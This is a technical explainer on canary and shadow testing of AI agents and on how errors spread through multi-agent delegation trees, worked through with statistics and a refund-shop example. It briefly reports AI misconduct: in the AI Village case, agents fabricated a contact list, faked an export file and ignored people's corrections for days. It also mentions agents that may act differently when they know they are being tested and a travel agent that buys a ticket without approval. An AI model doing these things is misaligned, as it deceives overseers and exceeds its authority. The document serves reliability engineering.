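In a shadow test, both versions receive the same complaints, so their results come in pairs. Both versions tend to fail on hard complaints, so a statistical test that treats the two sets of results as independent overestimates the noise in the difference between them and can miss a real regression.

Suppose a shadow test of 1,000 complaints gives these results:

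| | Current version correct | Current version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate correct** | 910 | 15 |
| **Candidate wrong** | 30 | 45 |

The current version is right on 940 complaints and the candidate on 925. *McNemar's test* uses only the 45 complaints on which exactly one version was right, and 30 of these favoured the current version. If the versions were equally good, each of the 45 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of 30 or more favouring the current version would be about 2%. This is evidence of a regression. In a test that ignores the pairing, the chance of a gap this large is about 9%, so the shop might wrongly dismiss the gap.

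The number of disagreements alone doesn't show whether a candidate is worse. Kübler and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions. Re-running the same model, or changing only the hardware or serving software, changed 1.3–2.8% of the scores without a significant loss of accuracy. One lower-precision version changed 8.7% of the scores, also without a detectable loss. Another changed 9.0% and was 0.79 percentage points less accurate, with significantly more answers going from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

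With about 20,000 questions, the researchers could detect a fall as small as 0.3 points in a larger model. Agents will probably need more cases because their results vary more. The number of pairs needed to detect a fall of a given size is proportional to the share of pairs that disagree, so an agent whose pairs disagree four times as often needs four times as many pairs.

Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions whose scores hardly ever change between runs. Doing so nearly halved one large benchmark while keeping most of the useful disagreements. This saves money when looking for a small general decline. But for an agent, it could remove the simple refund cases that the current version always gets right and a new prompt might break.

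### When the judge makes mistakes

LLM judges make two kinds of mistake: they miss failures and they flag good work. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of good results it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge reports

sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

The judge's errors multiply the real difference between the two versions' failure rates by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which makes it look smaller. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this factor is 0.75, and true failure rates of 2% and 3% appear as 6.5% and 7.25%. Because the difference is smaller and false flags add noise, detecting it takes about 17,900 tasks per group instead of 3,800.

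This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions. Suppose the candidate writes more persuasively, and the judge catches only 50% of its failures. The candidate's true failure rate is 3%, but the judge would report 6.35%, which is lower than the 6.5% it reports for the current version. The shop would wrongly conclude that the candidate is better, and more data would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

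*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), by Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at the software company FlowX.AI, describes one way this can happen. If an agent retrieves a wrong but convincing passage, an LLM judge may accept it too. Their system therefore also uses ordinary programs to check extracted values against the source document and test whether the items on an invoice add up to the total. The principle is sound, but their case study uses invented figures, so it doesn't show how much these checks help. The refund shop described earlier also uses a program like this to check each refund against the order price.

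When the shop needs a judge, people should also grade a random sample of each version's results without knowing which version produced them. At a 3% failure rate, 500 randomly chosen results contain about 15 failures, which is too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well, so the shop also needs test cases with known faults.

### Faults too rare for a canary

A fair objection to small canaries is that they miss the failures that matter most. The larger company runs 50,000 tasks a day, so its 1% canary handles 500. If a fault affects one task in 100,000, the canary has a 0.5% chance of encountering it on a given day and would need about 600 days, or 300,000 tasks, to have a 95% chance. After full release, the same fault would occur every two days on average.

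Running the canary longer or giving it more traffic helps only if the company can tolerate the fault a few times. At 25% of traffic, the candidate reaches 300,000 tasks in 24 days. But at any share, a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once requires enough tasks for it to occur three times on average. A company might accept three duplicate refunds, but not three deletions of customer records.

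Targeted tests can find some of these faults before release by simulating their triggers many times. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 complaints, a payment times out after it has gone through, and the candidate pays again in one of every ten such cases. The fault affects one complaint in 100,000, but 30 simulated timeouts have a 96% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9^30). This works only for triggers that someone has thought to test.

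Hard limits on actions can protect customers even from faults that nobody has anticipated. If the payment system blocks a second refund on the same order, the shop doesn't need to know why an agent might request one. Răduță and colleagues similarly enforce limits outside the model on the number of tool and model calls. Such limits work well for amounts, permissions and repeated actions, but no simple rule can block every misleading email. The shop should keep human approval where a fixed limit can't prevent severe harm, because even a long canary with no failures provides little evidence that such harm won't happen.

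## How one agent's error spreads through a delegation tree

The calculations in the previous section treat each task as one agent's success or failure. When an agent delegates, one mistake can affect the work of many agents, and the final answer can be wrong even though most of them did what they were told.

Suppose a supplier tells the refund shop that mugs made in March may crack. A manager asks the shop's lead agent to refund everyone who bought one and to warn them by email. The lead agent plans the work and starts three sub-agents, one each for orders from the website, the phone line and an online marketplace. Each sub-agent starts three more, one to find the orders, one to issue the refunds and one to write the emails. Each of those nine splits its list among three workers, so the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents.

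The lead agent writes "mugs sold in March" in its plan instead of "mugs made in March", but most of the faulty mugs were sold in April and May. The sub-agents find 410 orders from March, pay 410 refunds and send 410 emails. When the lead agent combines their results, the totals match and no agent has reported a problem, so it tells the manager that the recall is complete. The sub-agents have mostly refunded customers whose mugs are fine, and have not contacted most of the customers with faulty ones.

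Comparing the final list with the supplier's notice would reveal this error, but comparing each sub-agent's work with its instructions would not. Reid and colleagues call the lack of the first kind of comparison a "task verification gap", and count it among three conditions that make cascading failures more likely. The second is passing work between agents as free-form text, which gives a wrong output more ways to look valid. The third is running the same model throughout the tree, because the receiving agent then tends to have the same blind spots as the sender.

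The recall went wrong because every sub-agent inherited a wrong plan. Errors also spread when a parent agent accepts a sub-agent's wrong result as fact, when retries multiply the work, and when many agents run the same faulty version.

### A simple model of the spread

Assume that an error starts at the root, that every agent has *b* children, and that the error passes each handoff with probability *s*, independently of the other handoffs. The root then passes it to *bs* children on average, each of those passes it to *bs* of its own, and so on. With *L* levels below the root, the expected number of affected agents, including the root, is

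1 + *bs* + (*bs*)² + … + (*bs*)^*L*

For the recall tree, *b* = 3 and *L* = 3.

| Chance of passing a handoff (*s*) | Expected number of affected agents, out of 40 | Chance of reaching at least one of the 27 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 15% |
| 0.33 | 4.0 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 23.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 40 | 100% |

When *s* is below 1/*b*, which is 1/3 here, each level contains fewer affected agents than the one above it, so making the tree deeper adds little to the total. At *s* = 0.2, the expected total never exceeds 2.5, however many levels there are. When *s* is above 1/*b*, each level contains more affected agents than the one above it. At *s* = 0.5, a fourth level would raise the expected total from 8.1 to 13.2.

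The model is crude. It treats all errors as equally likely to pass a handoff, but a misspelt customer name and a plausible wrong date won't have the same chance. The formula only covers errors passed down the tree, but results also travel up it, and a lead agent that accepts a wrong result may start more sub-agents because of it. Agents that share files can also mislead each other without any handoff. The number of affected agents is a poor measure of harm, since one worker that can issue refunds may do more damage than 20 that can only search.

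The assumption that handoffs are independent is probably the most misleading, because the agents in a tree often run the same model. Suppose *s* averages 0.5 over many errors because the shared model always catches half of them and never catches the rest. The errors it catches stop at the root, and the others reach all 40 agents. The expected number of agents affected is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 40 = 20.5, compared with 8.1 under independence. If *s* averages 0.2, the same calculation gives 8.8 instead of 2.2. Real trees should fall between these extremes, because even identical agents vary from run to run.

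### Many agents with the same fault

A faulty version can affect many agents without any error passing between them. If the refund tool's description again lacks the words "in cents", all nine refund workers in the recall tree will underpay however good the parent's instructions are, so checking those instructions wouldn't help.

A rare fault also affects more tasks when each task uses many agents. If a fault independently affects 1% of agent runs, at least one of the 40 agents will have it in about 33% of root tasks (1 − 0.99^40).

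Using several models reduces the problem less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose at random |
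|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing every model in a tree with a more accurate one should reduce the number of errors, but other agents may be less likely to notice those that remain.

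This matters for any system in which agents vote. Suppose three agents answer a question with four options, and two of them are wrong. If those two chose their wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time and outvote the agent that was right. Otherwise all three answers would differ, and the system could ask a person. At HELM's rate of agreement, they would outvote it 60% of the time.

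Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. An agent's open-ended work also allows many more kinds of error than a question with four options, so the rate of agreement in a delegation tree could be quite different.

### A wrong plan inherited by every child

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, followed errors along a chain of three models. A "planner" answered a multiple-choice question, an "executor" answered it again after seeing the planner's answer, and a "critic" saw both answers and gave the final one. Barrak ran eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about code, logic and school exams. The study measures how well later agents correct an earlier answer, since the planner did not divide up the work and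 the models had no tools.

Barrak concludes that most of the errors left at the end began with the planner. But the number of errors the later steps removed depended heavily on which model went first. In the table, each combination answered the 263 exam questions once. The last column is calculated from the accuracies Barrak reports.

| Model in the first step | Answers | Wrong after the first step | Wrong at the end |
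|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |
| Claude | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 | 57 |

Later steps reduced the number of wrong answers by 61% when GPT-4o went first, but hardly at all when Gemini did. Gemini was the most accurate of the three models, so it probably failed mainly on questions that the others couldn't answer either. Reid and colleagues cite the study as showing that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors, which is true when Gemini goes first but not when GPT-4o does.

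These counts also give a rough estimate of *s*. If 84 of 213 errors survive two handoffs, about 63% survive each one (0.63² ≈ 0.39). For Gemini the figure is about 99%. Both are well above the one-in-three threshold for a tree with three children per agent. The estimates are rough because later steps introduced some of the final errors, and because a chain of exam answers is very different from a recall.

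A child can also inherit a conclusion that its parent has already corrected. Some agent frameworks start a sub-agent by copying the parent's whole working context, including notes that are no longer true. If the lead agent in the recall first wrote "sold in March" and later changed it to "made in March", each child would receive both.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested what small models do with such notes. In one task, the model sees a list of purchases and has to name the category with the highest spending. Groceries cost 40 and 30 dollars, and dining cost 50, 25 and 40, so the correct answer is dining. An outdated note, written before the later entries, puts groceries first. Every task can be solved without the note, so a model that answers "groceries" has usually relied on the note instead of the list.

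The researchers compared a child that saw only the evidence with one that also inherited a correct note and up to 32 copies of the outdated one. With all 32 copies, the results depended on the size of the model:

- Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, fell from 66% correct to about 47%.
- The 4B, 8B and 14B versions did 13 to 20 percentage points better than with the evidence alone, because they used the correct note and ignored the outdated copies.
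- The smallest model, 0.6B, showed almost no net change. The correct note helped it about as much as the outdated ones hurt.

The larger models were safe only while they could compare the outdated copies with the correct note. When the researchers removed that note and left the copies, all four models tested followed the outdated conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, although the list still contained the right answer. This condition is closer to the recall, where the child agents receive one wrong instruction and nothing that contradicts it.

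Thirty-two copies of a wrong note is an extreme number, and the damage to the 1.7B model disappeared when the outdated notes came before the correct one. On two sets of more realistic questions, inheriting both kinds of note made no model significantly worse than starting fresh. The models are far smaller than most companies would use for agents. The experiment shows that a child can follow its parent's wrong note despite available evidence, but not how often a large current model would do so.

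### A wrong result accepted as fact

Errors can also start at the bottom of the tree. Suppose the order database returns at most 100 results per search, and a worker in the recall reports "100 orders found". Its parent takes this as the total, and the refund and email agents work from the same list. The lead agent then receives three matching figures, which look like confirmation but all come from the same incomplete search.

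Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list instead of pointing out that there was no such list, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, spending more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. A person eventually had to stop the search.

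The agents in the Village worked as equals, without a delegation tree, and Reid and colleagues report the case second-hand. It still shows weaknesses in two common defences. Agents that had received no message about the belief picked it up from the file, so checking messages would have missed this spread. Using models from different companies also didn't stop them from accepting the same invention.

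The best-known classification of failures among agents is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 records of agents' work, from seven software frameworks, into 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. Reid and colleagues, using the revision of 26 October 2025, report that about one failure in three was a coordination problem between agents, such as withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, or acting differently from one's stated reasoning.

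The study's percentages changed between revisions, so *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failure types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 37% for misalignment between agents, apparently from an earlier revision based on just over 200 records. A language model labelled the full collection. Even accurate percentages would show only how common each type is among failures, not how likely a system is to fail or how far an error travels.

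Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't remove all of these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). This is plausible for the recall, where a more capable worker would still have followed the plan. But their evidence comes from systems built by 2025, so it can't show how many of the failures newer models would avoid.

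Barrak's emphasis on the first step also doesn't apply to every arrangement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision were more common than isolated mistakes in the first round, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups dropped a correct answer because only a minority held it. Sub-agents in a delegation tree may have a different problem, which is that they never see another view. A lead agent that asks its sub-agents to debate a conclusion could have both problems.

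### Retries that multiply work

Retrying a failed task is usually sensible, but retries at several levels multiply. If every agent in the recall tree tries each child up to three times, a single worker's job can run 3³ = 27 times. If every attempt fails, the number of agent runs grows from 40 to 1 + 9 + 81 + 729 = 820. A retry after a timeout can also repeat a side effect, as with the duplicate refunds described earlier. The original worker may also still be running, which the section on rollback covers.

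*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) describes 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. In one, an agent that checked other agents' work made the same tool call 54 times in 11 minutes, until a person stopped the run. Ordinary online services guard against runaway retries with a *circuit breaker*, software that blocks further calls when too many fail. A circuit breaker would not have stopped this loop because all 54 calls succeeded. The platform now also checks for lack of progress, such as four identical calls in a row.

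Repairs can spread damage to agents whose work was correct. After two components developed a fault, the platform's recovery software assigned repairs to five agents because it selected every component with tests covering the affected feature. Three of the five agents had working code and broke it. In the recall, the equivalent would be telling all nine refund workers to correct their payments because one refund was wrong.

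Earlier attempts can also make later ones fail. Another component produced the right events, but the platform's clean-up could not reach a log that still held events from previous runs. A test that expected one event found three and rejected the component, and no change to the component's code could have made it pass.

These incidents are good evidence that such failures happen in real use, but they can't show how often. They come from one platform, and the team that built it also diagnosed the faults and, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge, mostly recorded the interesting ones.

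### Checks at handoffs

A check doesn't have to be very good to limit the spread, because it runs again at every level. If *s* is 0.5 and a new check stops 60% of the errors that would otherwise pass, *s* falls to 0.2 and the expected number of affected agents in the recall tree falls from 8.1 to 2.2. This calculation assumes the check's misses are independent, so it's too optimistic if every handoff uses the same check.

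The simplest improvement is a *structured handoff*, in which the sender fills in fixed fields instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks a booking agent for a flight in plain text but doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot uses a form instead, the booking agent finds the airport field empty and asks which airport to use.

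Forms catch missing information much better than false information. In the recall, a "sale month" field containing "March" would pass any format check, but a field requiring the exact words of the supplier's notice would give each child agent a chance to spot the mismatch. In the AI Village, a label on the empty file stating who created it and from what source would have made the invention easier to recognise.

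Barrak's results are hard to interpret, though they seem to strongly support structured handoffs. Accuracy was higher with structured handoffs in 17 of 24 comparisons, and the changes ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 36. The largest gain came from three Claude steps on coding questions, where accuracy rose from 61% to 98%. However, Claude's first step in the structured version was right 96% of the time before it had handed anything over, compared with 54% for Claude working alone. Something other than the handoffs, perhaps the instructions or the answer format, must explain most of that gain.

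There is clearer support for selecting what to pass on. Hu and Ramachandran compared copying the whole context, including its 32 outdated notes, with passing only the evidence and the correct note. The selective handoff did better by 21 percentage points on their own tasks and by 7 and 10 points on the more realistic questions. These gains are the most that selection could achieve, because the researchers chose the correct note themselves and a parent agent that chooses for itself will sometimes pass on the wrong one.

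When a language model does the checking, it should preferably be a different model from the one that did the work. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. An ordinary program is enough to compare the order list with the supplier's batch numbers.

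Someone also has to check the combined result against the root task. Shaikh and colleagues' platform did this by starting the finished application and using it as a visitor's browser would. This revealed three faults that the separate checks had all missed, including a menu that linked to pages no agent had created. For the recall, the shop should compare the plan with the supplier's notice before any sub-agent starts. It should then compare the order list with the notice before the first refund, because a later check would find the same error only after the money had been paid out.

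Checks can also cause failures by blocking correct work. The recall tree has 39 handoffs from parent to child. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of correct handoffs, 55% of recalls will have at least one false rejection (1 − 0.98^39). Shaikh and colleagues report 12 incidents in which their platform's checks blocked correct work. In the most wasteful, a rule restricted an agent to files that an earlier diagnosis had named. The fault was in a different file, which the agent couldn't read, and the agent used 107 turns without an accepted change.

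The platform's detector for lack of progress had a similar flaw. It compared the names of the failing checks, which stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four defects or none. It therefore stopped work on a component that had gone from crashing to failing only two tests, and a run that had once completed all six components ended with three. Operators should test their checks on both known-correct work and planted errors. Shaikh and colleagues' platform does this each time it starts.

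### When several agents do better than one

Despite these risks, a group of agents can be more accurate than one. On Barrak's exam questions, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time in the first step of the chain. After two more steps by GPT-4o, 77% of the final answers were right. When Claude and Gemini did the later steps instead, 91% were right.

Gemini alone scored 92%, though, and the best chain, which used Gemini for all three steps, scored 94%. That difference is three correct answers out of 263 and could easily be luck. Barrak also found that the structured chains cost two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer. Extra steps helped the weaker models considerably but barely helped the strongest one. One model could answer these short questions in a single reply, so the study is weak evidence about jobs too large for one agent, where splitting the work has more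 to offer.

A child agent that ignored its parent's conclusions would not inherit the parent's errors, but it would also lose the benefit of correct conclusions and have to redo the work. In Hu and Ramachandran's experiment, one correct note from the parent raised the 1.7B model's score from 66% to 97%.

Reid and colleagues advise first asking whether a fixed workflow could do the job without autonomous agents. In the recall, if the shop records batch numbers with its orders, a single database query could find every affected order. The query would replace the three agents that search for orders, their nine workers, and all the handoffs between them.

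## Testing a new version inside a delegation tree

In the canary described earlier, the refund shop gives each complaint to one version from start to finish. A delegated task is harder to assign to one version because it starts many agents, and a simple router picks a version each time an agent starts.

Suppose the router gives each new agent the candidate with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that a tree of *N* agents includes at least one candidate is

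1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*

| Agents in the tree | 1% canary | 5% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 11 | 10% | 43% |
| 40 | 33% | 87% |

The canary sizes are realistic, since *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting new versions at 1–5% of traffic. Anthropic tells its lead research agent that complex questions may need more than ten subagents, which makes a tree of at least 11 agents. The recall in the previous section used 40 agents. If a team tried to expose 5% of such recalls to the candidate by giving each agent a separate 5% chance of running it, 87% of the recalls would include at least one candidate agent.

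Those recalls would still provide little evidence about the candidate, because on average only two of the 40 agents would run it. A recall in which every agent runs the candidate would practically never occur, although the shop plans to run all 40 on it after the rollout.

Comparing tasks that included a candidate with tasks that didn't would also be unfair, because larger trees are more likely to include one. Suppose half the tasks use 5 agents and fail 4% of the time, the other half use 40 agents and fail 20% of the time, and the candidate is exactly as good as the current version. With a 5% canary, tasks that included a candidate would fail 17% of the time, and the others would fail 6% of the time.

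### Choosing the version once, at the root

The shop can avoid these problems by choosing the version when the root task arrives and passing that choice to every agent below it.

1. The router draws a version before any agent starts. In a 5% canary, 5% of recalls get the candidate.
2. It saves the choice, together with an identifier for the root task, where no agent can edit it.
3. Whenever an agent starts another, the surrounding software attaches both labels to the new agent's job.
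4. The software that launches agents starts the version named on the label. If the label is missing or that version is unavailable, it stops with an error.
5. Retries, queued messages and scheduled follow-ups keep the same labels.
6. When the recall ends, a program checks the logs to confirm that every agent ran the assigned version.

Software has to attach the labels because a language model might leave them out, and an agent that reads "candidate" in its instructions might behave as though it were being tested. If a label is missing, stopping with an error is safer than falling back on a default, which on some platforms is the newest version. For the final check, each agent's log should include more than a version number. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the exact versions of the model, prompt, policy and the software around each tool.

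Existing software can do part of this. Temporal is a company whose software runs long jobs and resumes them after a crash. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, an operator can "pin" a type of job, so that each job finishes on the version where it started, while a chosen percentage of new jobs start on the new version. If a parent job instead moves to new versions automatically, the jobs it starts do so too by default. Each version belongs to one deployment, so a shop that deploys its refund and email agents separately would probably have to pass the root's choice of version between them itself. It could do so by naming the version explicitly as each job starts. According to an answer in *Worker versioning and workflow routing*, a thread on Temporal's user forum, such a job ignores later routing changes, and someone has to move it manually.

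For agents that run for weeks, Temporal recommends pinning the job to one version but letting it upgrade when it restarts with a fresh history. The operator then doesn't have to keep old versions running, but a single root task would include work from two versions. During a canary, the shop should keep each root task on one version until the task finishes.

### Which versions to release together

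If its 27 workers all run the same version, the recall tree has six roles: the lead agent, the agents for each sales channel, the search, refund and email agents, and the workers. With two live versions of each role, there are 2^6 = 64 combinations. The shop intends to run only two, all current and all candidate. Detecting a rise in failures from 2% to 3% takes 3,800 tasks, as calculated earlier, so testing every combination this way would take about 243,000 recalls. Six well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pairing of versions between any two roles, but they could miss a fault that appears only when three roles run particular versions.

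The shop can upgrade one role at a time or all roles together. Suppose the new search agent reports order totals in cents, and the new refund agent expects cents. Suppose also that the developers removed the batch number check from both agents, each time because the other agent seemed to do it.

| Search agent | Refund agent | Effect of the unit change | Who checks batch numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
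| Current | Current | Correct refund | Both |
| Candidate | Current | 100 times too much | Refund agent |
| Current | Candidate | A hundredth of the right amount | Search agent |
| Candidate | Candidate | Correct refund | Nobody |

Upgrading one role at a time reveals the clash over units immediately. In this kind of fault, which Qin and colleagues list first among the ways an upgrade can fail, the part of the system that plans the work calls the new component under outdated assumptions. The missing check is revealed only when the second agent changes. Upgrading this way makes it easy to see which change caused a problem, but it is slow, since six canaries of 24 days each take 144 days. The unit change could also never pass, because whichever agent changes first pays the wrong amount.

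Releasing the new versions as a set tests the combination that will run in production, so the first canary exposes the missing check. It doesn't expose the clash over units, which matters only if old and new versions later run together. Problems in a set are also harder to trace to one agent, and an improvement in one role can hide a regression in another. If the new search agent raises the share of correct recalls by 3 percentage points and the new email agent lowers it by 2, the canary shows only a 1-point improvement.

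Releasing the new versions as a set is usually better for changes that depend on each other, provided the developers have already replaced each role separately in replays. If the set fails, they can restore the current version of one role at a time in a replay until the fault disappears. Upgrading one role suits a change that doesn't affect the format or duties of the others. Eclipse LMOS gives the example of releasing a new billing agent to a small group of users first. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on canary releases for robots, describes a similar choice between changing a whole fleet at once and letting each robot change on its own schedule, but it tested only single simulated arms and leaves the fleet problem to future work.

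Like any candidate, the set needs one identifier and must stay frozen during the canary. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tools that package agents with their dependencies, but notes that a record of a version doesn't show that anyone validated the change. Agents can also change the set themselves, and *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) rules out such changes during a canary. A lead agent does ordinary work when it writes new instructions for its sub-agents on each task, but it creates a new version if it saves an improved prompt for future sub-agents.

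### Shadowing one branch of the tree

Shadowing an agent at the bottom of the tree works much like shadowing a single agent. The candidate receives a copy of the instructions and files that the parent gave the current worker, and the parent receives only the current worker's result. An agent higher up also starts other agents, and the operator can handle a candidate's attempts to do so in three ways.

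- Stop the run there and compare the instructions that each version would have sent. This is cheap and would reveal "sold in March" in a plan, but it doesn't show what the sub-agents would have done.
- Give the candidate the results that the current version's sub-agents returned. This works only if it asked for the same thing. A candidate that divides the orders by month has no use for results divided by sales channel.
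- Let the candidate start its own sub-agents, so that the whole branch runs in shadow.

If the whole branch runs, every payment, email and file below the candidate must go to a simulation shared by all the agents in the branch. When a shadow worker refunds an order, the shadow email agent must be able to find that refund, and a second refund worker must see that nothing is left to pay. The branch also needs its own copies of shared files, and its messages must not reach live agents. The biggest danger is that an agent several levels down starts without the shadow label and issues real refunds, so the launching software should give restricted credentials to every descendant of a shadow agent.

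The cost of shadowing depends on where the branch begins. If all 40 agents in the recall tree cost the same, shadowing one worker adds 2.5% to the cost of the recall, shadowing one sales channel's branch of 13 agents adds 33%, and shadowing the whole tree adds 100%. Each extra level roughly triples the size of the tree. Repeating the whole recall nine times to average out random variation takes 360 agent runs. Even running the tree once is expensive, since Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A candidate may also start many more agents than the current version, so the shadow branch needs a limit on its size. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions.

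Judging only the changed agent can miss harm elsewhere in the tree. Suppose the new search agent finds 30 orders that the current one missed, and adds a note to every order. The list is now too long for the email agent to read at once, so the last 80 customers get no warning, and the recall goes worse even though the search agent has improved. Conversely, a new version may produce a worse result that its parent agent catches and fixes before it does any damage.

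An ordinary shadow test won't reveal either effect, because the live parent continues with the current version's result. To detect them, the shop can copy the parent's state at the moment the result arrived, give the copy the candidate's result, and simulate the rest of the recall. This is worth doing mainly when the two results differ in substance.

The final result should be judged on several separate counts. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, describe a travel agent that reaches the right destination by buying a ticket without the required approval. They propose judging the outcome, the authority for each action, the obligations still open and the human work involved separately, so that a good outcome can't cancel out a forbidden purchase. They also fix in advance which agents are under test and which are part of the surroundings. If the shop tests only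 the search role, the email agent is part of the surroundings, so its version must stay the same. Their travel and factory cases are constructed examples, so the method has yet to be tried in practice.

### When the candidate affects the comparison group

Assigning whole recalls to one version separates the agents but not the resources they share, such as customer notes, files and queues. Suppose the current version normally gets 2% of delegated tasks wrong, while the candidate gets 5% wrong because it saves false notes about customers. The current version reads those notes, so its error rate rises to 5% too. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, and only an absolute limit on errors, as recommended earlier for any canary, would reveal the damage.

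The current version can also make the candidate look better than it is. For example, the current version's agents might keep a shared index of orders up to date, while the candidate's agents only read it. During a 5% canary, the current version's agents still handle 95% of the work and keep the index fresh. After the rollout, no agent updates the index, and searches slowly become less complete.

Temporal warns that if one version runs short of capacity, jobs queued for it can delay jobs for the other. In its example, each version is supposed to get half the new jobs, but if all the current version's servers fail, the new version doesn't get its half either. An operator who looks only at delays might blame the new version for a problem with the current one.

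Google recommends that when a system processes items in several stages, all the workers for one item come from the same pool, either canary or control. Assigning the version at the root achieves this if each version has its own workers. The shop should keep the candidate's notes separate and also give each version its own queues and working files, which should start as identical copies.

The old and new versions usually have to share the order database and the payment company. Pinning can't protect data that other jobs also use, though Temporal's *Announcing Worker Versioning Public Preview* promotes it as a way to stop worrying about compatibility between the parts of a job. Meiklejohn's university lecture slides, *Reliably Releasing Software*, point out that during a gradual upgrade the new version may be incompatible with the old database, and the old version with the new database. The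 usual solution is to change the database first, to a form that both versions can read.

### Faults that depend on the number of candidates

Some faults occur only when two candidates meet. If the shop assigned the version at the root, candidates working on the same recall meet all the time, but candidates from different root tasks meet only by chance, for example when two tasks concern the same customer. With a 5% candidate share and random pairing, 0.05² = 0.25% of encounters between agents from different root tasks involve two candidates, 9.5% involve one, and 90.25% involve none.

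Suppose a large company has 10,000 such encounters a day, and in 1% of encounters between two candidates, each waits for the other to finish with the customer's record, so neither task ever ends. A 5% canary produces 25 encounters between candidates a day, so the fault occurs about once every four days. Full release would increase the candidate's share 20-fold, but the fault would occur 100 times a day, which is 400 times as often.

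As the candidate's share of traffic grows, the added load can cause a sudden failure rather than a gradual one. Suppose the payment system can handle 1,000 calls a minute, the current version makes 600, and the candidate makes twice as many for the same work. The system receives 630 calls a minute when the candidate's share is 5% and 900 when it is 50%, and it is overloaded once the share passes two thirds. Google notes that some measures, such as queue length, may need a large canary before they give a clear signal.

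Agents that never communicate can cause similar trouble by reacting in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a market where many shopping agents switch to a seller that has just cut its price. The seller responds to the rush by raising the price, and the agents all move to the next seller. A new version running in 5% of the shopping agents might barely affect the price, so its canary would look normal.

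One response is to assign versions by group, where each group contains agents that often interact. If the shop uses only the candidate for one warehouse's orders, the agents working on those orders will mostly interact with other copies of the candidate. But if the shop has 20 warehouses, a 5% canary includes only one of them, and the shop can't easily separate the effect of the version from the peculiarities of that warehouse.

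### Isolated environments and planted faults

A safer way to test many candidates together is to fill an isolated copy of the system with them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an earlier report from Reid and colleagues' group, recommends increasing the number of agents in a simulation to find tipping points, where the behaviour of the whole system changes. The shop might run 10 recalls at once, then 100, then 1,000. Gretz and colleagues also deploy the complete candidate before production, with real agents, models and tools. They compare its success with the previous version's and check what happens when agents compete for capacity with people using the same system.

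These environments leave things out. The 2025 report lists simplified tools, short runs and artificial scenarios among the causes of blind spots. It adds that a detailed simulation can resemble a general type of system but is hard to match to a particular deployment. It suggests multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger for less trustworthy simulations. If the simulation shows no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it is better to start with the highest failure rate consistent with the data. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, so a safety factor of five gives 5%.

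Testing with real work can also miss problems. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a pilot often has more human supervision than the final system, which can hide coordination problems. If a manager reads every recall plan during the pilot and corrects the mistake "sold in March", the recalls succeed. Once the manager stops reading the plans, the same mistake goes uncorrected. The shop should therefore count each correction as a failure of the tree.

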